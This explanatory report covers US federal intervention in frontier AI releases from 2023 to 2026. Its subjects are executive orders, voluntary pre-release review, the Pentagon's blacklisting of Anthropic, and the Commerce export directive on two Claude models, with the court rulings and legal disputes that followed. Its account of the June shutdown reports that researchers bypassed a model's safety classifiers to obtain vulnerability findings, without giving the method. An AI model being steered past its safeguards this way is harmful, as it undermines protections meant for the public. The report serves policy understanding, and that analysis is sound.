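# Government intervention in frontier AI releases: party and industry divisions in the United States, and whether policy outlasts a president

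## What the federal government can do about a model release

The United States has no general law on when a company may release a new AI model. Since 2023, two presidents have instead used executive orders (written instructions to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke alone), agreements with developers, and older defence and trade laws. Joe Biden, a Democrat, used an order to make developers report the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. By June 2026, his administration was deciding who could use particular models. It required a licence before any foreign national could use two models from the developer Anthropic, and it asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

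Observers explain the turn differently. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the models themselves forced it, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software security flaws very quickly. The scholar Alondra Nelson saw less of a break. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Nelson describing the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", with trade restrictions, industrial policy and immigration controls used in place of ordinary rules. Officials do not concede a reversal. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents an order that Trump signed that June as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity together. Axios' explanation accounts better for the timing,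 and Nelson's for the choice of tools, since the strongest step of 2026 relied on export law.

### Kinds of model and kinds of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though the term has no fixed legal boundary. The order of 2 June 2026 (the review order) set up voluntary pre-release review, in which the government, or someone acting for it, tests a model before the public can use it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore be a frontier model in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the government's category.

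Release means making a model available to people outside its developer. Most leading American companies sell access over the internet and keep the model on servers they control. A company can also limit access to chosen customers, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. A staged release begins with selected users and widens later. The review order assumes a staged release, in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, and then to the public.

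A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because the copies sit on other people's machines, so any government control over it has to come before publication. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the voluntary review would leave out some open-weight models. Those models would skip the check before release, and officials could not withdraw them afterward.

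### The instruments, from a request to a statute

A request to the company is the weakest form of intervention. Anyone in the government can make one, no law obliges the company to agree, and either side can easily drop the matter. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. In July, after negotiations with the government, OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, and the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. But Anthropic had lost the use of two models only weeks earlier, and Axios concluded that AI companies now "need to keep the government happy". The force of a request depends on what the company thinks officials might do next. Requests also leave very little on record for a later administration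 to revoke or continue.

A voluntary agreement is a written arrangement that both an agency and a company must sign. Either can end it within days or weeks, by withdrawing under its terms or letting it lapse. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden, signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, said the work built on Biden's order and on developers' promises to his administration. Trump revoked the order, and his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recounts that CAISI kept testing models, though many had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft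 and xAI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives. It also notes that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Agreements also need staff to carry them out. In July 2026, Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI plan. A president who disliked the agreements could stop them from being carried out by underfunding the office, without canceling any of them.

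Two later arrangements from 2026 are also voluntary, and outsiders can check less of them. The administration met its 1 August deadline for the review order's framework, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials can rewrite or abandon an unpublished framework without outsiders noticing. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead,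 projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

The government can also set conditions as a large customer. Any agency can write them into its contracts, and a president can tell all agencies to do so, but they bind only companies that want federal work. In NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, the administration told defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no vendor could switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement concerns models already in use, but it also affects releases, because a developer bound by it could not decide alone to withdraw a faulty version from the military. An agency can also refuse to buy. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company, according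 to Axios. About two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around the label.

A new president can withdraw a memorandum in a day, but clauses in signed contracts remain until the parties amend them, the contract expires or the government terminates it, which can take years. On 29 September 2026, for example, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein advised clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts would keep their wording until someone changed each of them.

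A company can refuse the measures described so far, though it may lose business or damage relations by doing so. It cannot lawfully refuse a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it. The president imposes the duty by executive order, and the Commerce Department collects the reports. Biden did this in October 2023 with the order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A reporting duty informs officials about a model but doesn't let them stop it. Even so, Republicans and the industry called Biden's use of the act an overreach, and as of July 2026 Trump had not invoked it for AI, according to Axios. A successor can end such a duty by signing another order, and the next president can restore it just as quickly, provided Congress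 keeps renewing the act, most of which expires periodically.

The Commerce Department can stop or undo a model release by requiring an export licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Usually the department publishes a rule that applies to everyone who sells a given technology. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement on one company immediately and without a public rulemaking. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the requirement can also cover a company's foreign staff and customers in the country. The Commerce directive, the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, covered every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

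The department can withdraw such a letter or grant the licence on the same day, and a new administration could do either without anyone's consent. It is harder for a company to escape the requirement if the department objects, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that companies normally use to sue agencies. The claims still available to companies are narrower and slower.

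Export law also helps explain an apparent contradiction in June 2026. Trump's review order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing them, but ten days later his Commerce Department demanded a licence. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal authority. Companies that read the order as a promise against all licensing misread it.

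A statute is the strongest instrument and the hardest to get. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. Repeal requires the same steps, so it takes at least months and often never happens. A president who opposes a law can enforce it weakly, and courts can strike it down, but a new president cannot revoke it on inauguration day. Axios reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by July 2026, despite years of effort by members of both parties.

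The more forceful of these instruments do not necessarily last longer. An export letter can take a product used by millions off the market, but officials can withdraw it about as fast as they can withdraw a request. A contract clause applies to far fewer companies but may remain in effect after the president who wanted it leaves office. All the instruments the Trump administration used on model releases in 2026 are ones a successor could drop without asking Congress.

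### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an order that includes a duty to report safety tests | Federal Register |
| August 2024 | The AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Axios |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Axios |
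| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Digital Policy Alert |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the review order | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic receives the Commerce directive and disables two models | Just Security |
| June 2026 | The White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users | Semafor |
| July 2026 | OpenAI announces the wide release of GPT-5.6 | Axios |
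| 1 August 2026 | The deadline for the voluntary review framework, which the White House meets | Constantin |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord | Mascellino |

### What it means for a policy to persist

The next president takes office in January 2029. A policy persists if it survives a change of president, and it can do so at three levels: the legal instrument, the function that instrument performed, and the overall direction of policy, towards more or less government control over releases.

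Policy can change at one level and not at another. Suppose a president orders every developer to send its safety test results to an office in the Commerce Department, and her successor revokes the order. Three developers keep sending their results under agreements with the same office, because they want its staff to test their models against classified material that no company can get. The order, which was the policy's instrument, has ended, but its function continues for those three developers. The direction of policy depends on what else the successor does. If he also promises never to delay a release, policy has moved towards less control even though the office still receives results.

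So two people can agree on the facts of a presidential handover and still disagree about whether the policy survived. A successor might also do the reverse, keeping the review order in force but letting the testing under it dwindle.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what a successor would do. Case records, such as orders, letters and company announcements, establish what officials did and when, but they are poor guides to motive, especially where Anthropic and the government give different accounts. Public statements show which positions politicians and executives are willing to own, though such statements commit them to little and they can change their minds. Political spending reveals more about what companies want because it costs them money, but a donor usually wants several things at once. A vote puts a legislator on record, often on a bill that bundles AI with other matters. Surveys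 measure what people tell a pollster about a subject that many of them have hardly considered. Experiments can also test whether a party cue, meaning word of which party or leader backs a policy, changes the answer, though a questionnaire doesn't reproduce the conditions of a campaign. Earlier changes of president are the only direct record of what survives a handover, but there are few of them and most concern other technologies. Only forecasts address 2029 itself, and they are only as good as the forecasters' reasoning and track records.

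## The 2026 orders against Anthropic and its models

The federal government issued orders against Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026. In March the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred the company from its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In June the Commerce Department restricted who could use two new Claude models. The two departments acted under different laws and gave different reasons. Anthropic's defenders suspect that the June action was a continuation of the March one, while officials say it was a response to a security flaw.

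### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, set out this largely undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

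Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the government should make such judgments. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened that if it refused he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

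Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also cited the company's conduct, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

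His charge that Anthropic wanted a say in operations rested on two episodes. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned to another contractor the use of Claude in a particular operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

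### Two statutes and two conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first law, section 3252 of title 10, lets a defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power in different words, but requires all challenges under it to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

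On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim against the first designation, which she had kept suspended for more than five months. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The required risk assessment had come from the wrong official, since the department's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

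The technical evidence was particularly damaging to the government's case. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't see, alter or switch off a Claude model once the department has installed it. Government lawyers then argued more narrowly that the company might put something harmful into a future version. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, and the government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. That argument assumes that Anthropic's contractual limits affect military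 operations even without a hidden off switch, but Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

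The statutory question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act refers to someone who may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, which makes Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the act as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) endorses her warning. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its summary of the disagreement is precise and quotes both opinions.

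The courts disagreed partly because of the difference in wording, since "subvert" suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate". Lin also found unlawful retaliation where the D.C. Circuit did not, and that split came from how far the judges would defer to the Pentagon rather than from the wording. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case, it had already weighed one company's financial loss against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

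As a result, the designation under section 3252 is void, and Lin's ruling blocks both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force and keeps Anthropic out of the military procurement it covers. On 13 October the company asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

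### The June memorandum on vendors' control

While both suits were pending, the administration addressed the worry in Michael's memo with a purchasing rule. NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June, requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces rely on. It applies to every company that sells such systems to defence and intelligence agencies, whereas the designation excluded only one company.

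NSPM-11 does not settle the original dispute, which was over Anthropic's limits on what its customer could do with Claude. Its rule against switching off or altering a system restricts only what the vendor can do, so a company could comply and still ban mass surveillance in its terms. Hegseth's January instruction addresses such bans by requiring "any lawful use" clauses, but it covers only the Pentagon. For a model its maker cannot access, such as the Claude version already installed on military systems, the June rule mostly affects replacement. Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one, and the government can now insist on approving the change.

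### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Four days after the memorandum, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic said the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

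Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and said the government acted after learning of Amazon's report. How the report reached the White House is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the matter with officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee.

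Amodei then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Politico reporting cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had never before mentioned a national security threat.

Anthropic received the Commerce directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the requirement and says Lutnick gave no basis for it. Reuters, which also saw the letter,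 reported that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports could be accurate if he named the risk but offered no evidence that it applied to these models.

Lutnick's order covered foreign persons, a term that excludes lawful permanent residents under the export rules, so Americans and many immigrants could have kept their access. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, called the order a probable misunderstanding. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. No document confirms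 this or shows whether Commerce expected Americans to lose access.

### Easing and withdrawal, 26 to 30 June

Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote of "significant progress" and said his department had assessed the risk of the model being diverted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Fable 5 was still blocked that day and that people close to the talks could not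 say when it would return.

So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the department was concerned about who could use the models, because Commerce could approve each recipient of Mythos by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

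According to Anthropic's more detailed public account, the company promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant safeguard bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of these commitments built on testing work that had begun nearly two years earlier. It is not known whether Lutnick required all of them or Anthropic volunteered some.

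The company also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests in ordinary programming work. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic and the government kept discussing which other organisations should receive Mythos, so in practice officials still had some influence over access to that model.

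### The two accounts of the flaw

The government's case comes mostly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with Anthropic's. Sacks says that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic says that a tester found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The press reported a third explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this report had a single source.

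| Question | Government side | Anthropic side | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Grave, according to Sacks | Minor, with results other public models could match | Anthropic lists the models it retested; the government's technical findings are unknown |
| Did the company refuse to act? | Yes, officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal | It had 90 minutes and no earlier warning | Sacks spoke by name; the deadline comes from an unnamed source |
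| Did officials test the model themselves? | Kessler said the decision rested on their own evaluation | Officials offered only verbal evidence | Kessler's testimony is on record; the evaluation's contents are unknown |
| Was China a reason? | Lutnick cited possible military-intelligence use | The White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos | The letter documents a general risk; the report of actual access has one source |

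Anthropic's claim about other models is the easiest to test. The company named three, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, that found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned that code and described only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities. The company chose and ran the tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat them, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

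If the retests are right, an attacker who used the bypass gained nothing that other products did not already offer. Officials could still have worried that safeguards meant to contain an exceptionally capable model had been bypassed within three days of its launch, and that the next bypass might unlock more of its capabilities. Anthropic had said when it launched Fable that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It relied on several layers of defence so that most bypasses would be minor and serious ones would be expensive to find.

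The accounts of whether Anthropic refused conflict less than they appear to. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic's own statements neither confirm nor deny an earlier request. The company may well have declined to pull a product over a flaw it considered trivial. If so, Sacks could fairly call that a refusal, and Anthropic could still fairly say that 90 minutes gave it no chance to respond. It is not known whether officials would have accepted a quick repair. Anthropic built one within the next 18 days.

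Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This also counts against the government, though Anthropic is the only source for it. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk, he answered that this work belonged to CAISI.

### Which law the letter cited

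The June letter was an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never before used one to try to keep an entire product from every foreign person in the world.

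Accounts of the legal basis differ because several lawyers wrote theirs before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Just Security wrongly pointed to the department's power over exports that might help to make weapons of mass destruction. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter was published, Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Reuters described the same two grounds without giving the section numbers. Four members of the House also cited section 744.22, specifically paragraph (b), in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their letter places the section in title 14 of the federal regulations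 at one point and, correctly, in title 15 at another.

Neither provision fits the order easily. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick's restriction applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Chinese spy agency. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology for control, and the House members asked whether the department had followed it.

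In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but need not approve a letter telling a company that it must apply. That may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether a letter that also relies on section 4817 must follow that section's own procedure.

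### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The harder problem is that it is unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Customers send text to models running on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, and get text back. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

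The clearest case is the model weights, which are the technology itself. Showing them to a foreign engineer in California plausibly counts as a deemed export. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Fable's answers might also qualify as controlled "technology," which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Instructions for building a restricted hacking tool could meet that definition, but most of what Fable produces is ordinary information that probably would not. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and that argument depends on the disputed facts.

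The government's legal authority is weakest over access itself, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover such use. He still calls the government's authority plausible, unlike the Pentagon's designation, which he considers dubious. He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so he was not inclined to give the government the benefit of the doubt.

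The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. It focuses on the word "release", since only a release of technology or source code can be a deemed export. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Someone who types a question into Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. If that exchange is not a release, the department had no power to restrict foreign users in the United States.

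Commerce could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own system on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers with a comparison from software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that people can barely read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is a good one, but distillation on an industrial scale may be far more practical than reconstructing source code, and a court that accepted the government's evidence on this point might treat the two differently.

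Other legal routes also had obstacles. The department could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, as a Biden-era rule had done, but Trump's officials rescinded that rule in May 2025. The emergency law behind financial sanctions covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's answers. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech raised this kind of argument in a lawsuit against the directive. The directive's withdrawal a week later made a ruling on the central question less likely, since courts usually decline to judge an order that no longer restrains anyone.

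On the arguments published so far, the order was at most partly lawful. It probably applied lawfully to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle model weights, but applying it to hundreds of millions of ordinary users depended on a reading of "release" that the department had never adopted in a public rule.

### Motive and precedent

Anthropic's history with the administration gives reason to suspect that the June directive was punishment. Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company in February and March, and Hegseth said the directive proved he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If Anthropic's retests are accurate, the government singled out one product for abilities that several have.

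The evidence for a real security concern is also substantial. The warning began with Amazon, an investor with reason to want Fable to succeed. Commerce, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and it withdrew the letter after Anthropic changed the safeguards and made commitments about future models. Anthropic was back on the market in under three weeks, which a department trying to ruin the company would be unlikely to allow. That same month, administration officials also asked OpenAI, with which they had no comparable feud, to limit its next release.

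This case alone can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic was both the company on the worst terms with the administration and the maker of the model that officials feared most. Both explanations could also be true, if officials were genuinely alarmed and also unwilling to give Anthropic in particular more time. A comparable flaw in a rival's model would be a better test. If the department gave that rival two weeks to repair it quietly, the case that the orders were punishment would be much stronger.

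The directive is a weaker precedent in law than in practice. No court has approved the theory that use is export, and no published rule states what would trigger a letter to another developer. Hoefer describes two standards the government might have applied. It could restrict a model only if the model gave adversaries something they could not get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if others offered the same capability. Lutnick's withdrawal does not fit either standard neatly, because Fable's capabilities were the same on 30 June as on 12 June, while its safeguards and Anthropic's promises to the government had changed.

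Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary process. A later administration would inherit those tools whether or not it kept any of Trump's orders, and could send a similar letter to a different company on its first day. It would also inherit the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturned it. Under that reading, a Democratic defence secretary could exclude a contractor whose terms of service interfered with the department's work, without showing that the contractor intended harm.

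## Voluntary review and staged releases in 2026

In June 2026, while the Commerce directive was keeping two Anthropic models offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. It first offered the model only to customers whom officials had cleared, then released it widely in July. As far as has been reported, officials cited no law requiring the company to wait. The review order that Trump had signed on 2 June makes review voluntary, and agencies had not yet finished the framework it called for.

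### What the review order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to build the classified test of cyber abilities and to design a framework with developers. The text in the Federal Register lets a developer ask whether a model is covered while still developing it. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company that stays out of the process may never learn whether its model is covered.

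The order doesn't specify who examines a covered model once the government has it. CAISI had been doing such work, but the order gives it no named role and requires the three agencies only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much of the review would be public.

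The review window is at most the 30 days before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, not the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer that cooperated fully could wait a month for the government and then for as long as the partner stage lasted. Officials have no duty to reach a verdict by the end of the month, or at all.

The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence and sets no penalty for declining. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that hands over a model can't sue under the order if officials keep the model for longer than 30 days or let its details leak.

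Developers that decline to take part also face risks. Mondaq's legal briefing *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* lists national security scrutiny and damage to reputation, and suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes a similar view. It calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses the mechanisms that support it, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. Both publications advised clients on what might happen, since no developer had yet declined.

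### From the May draft to the signed order

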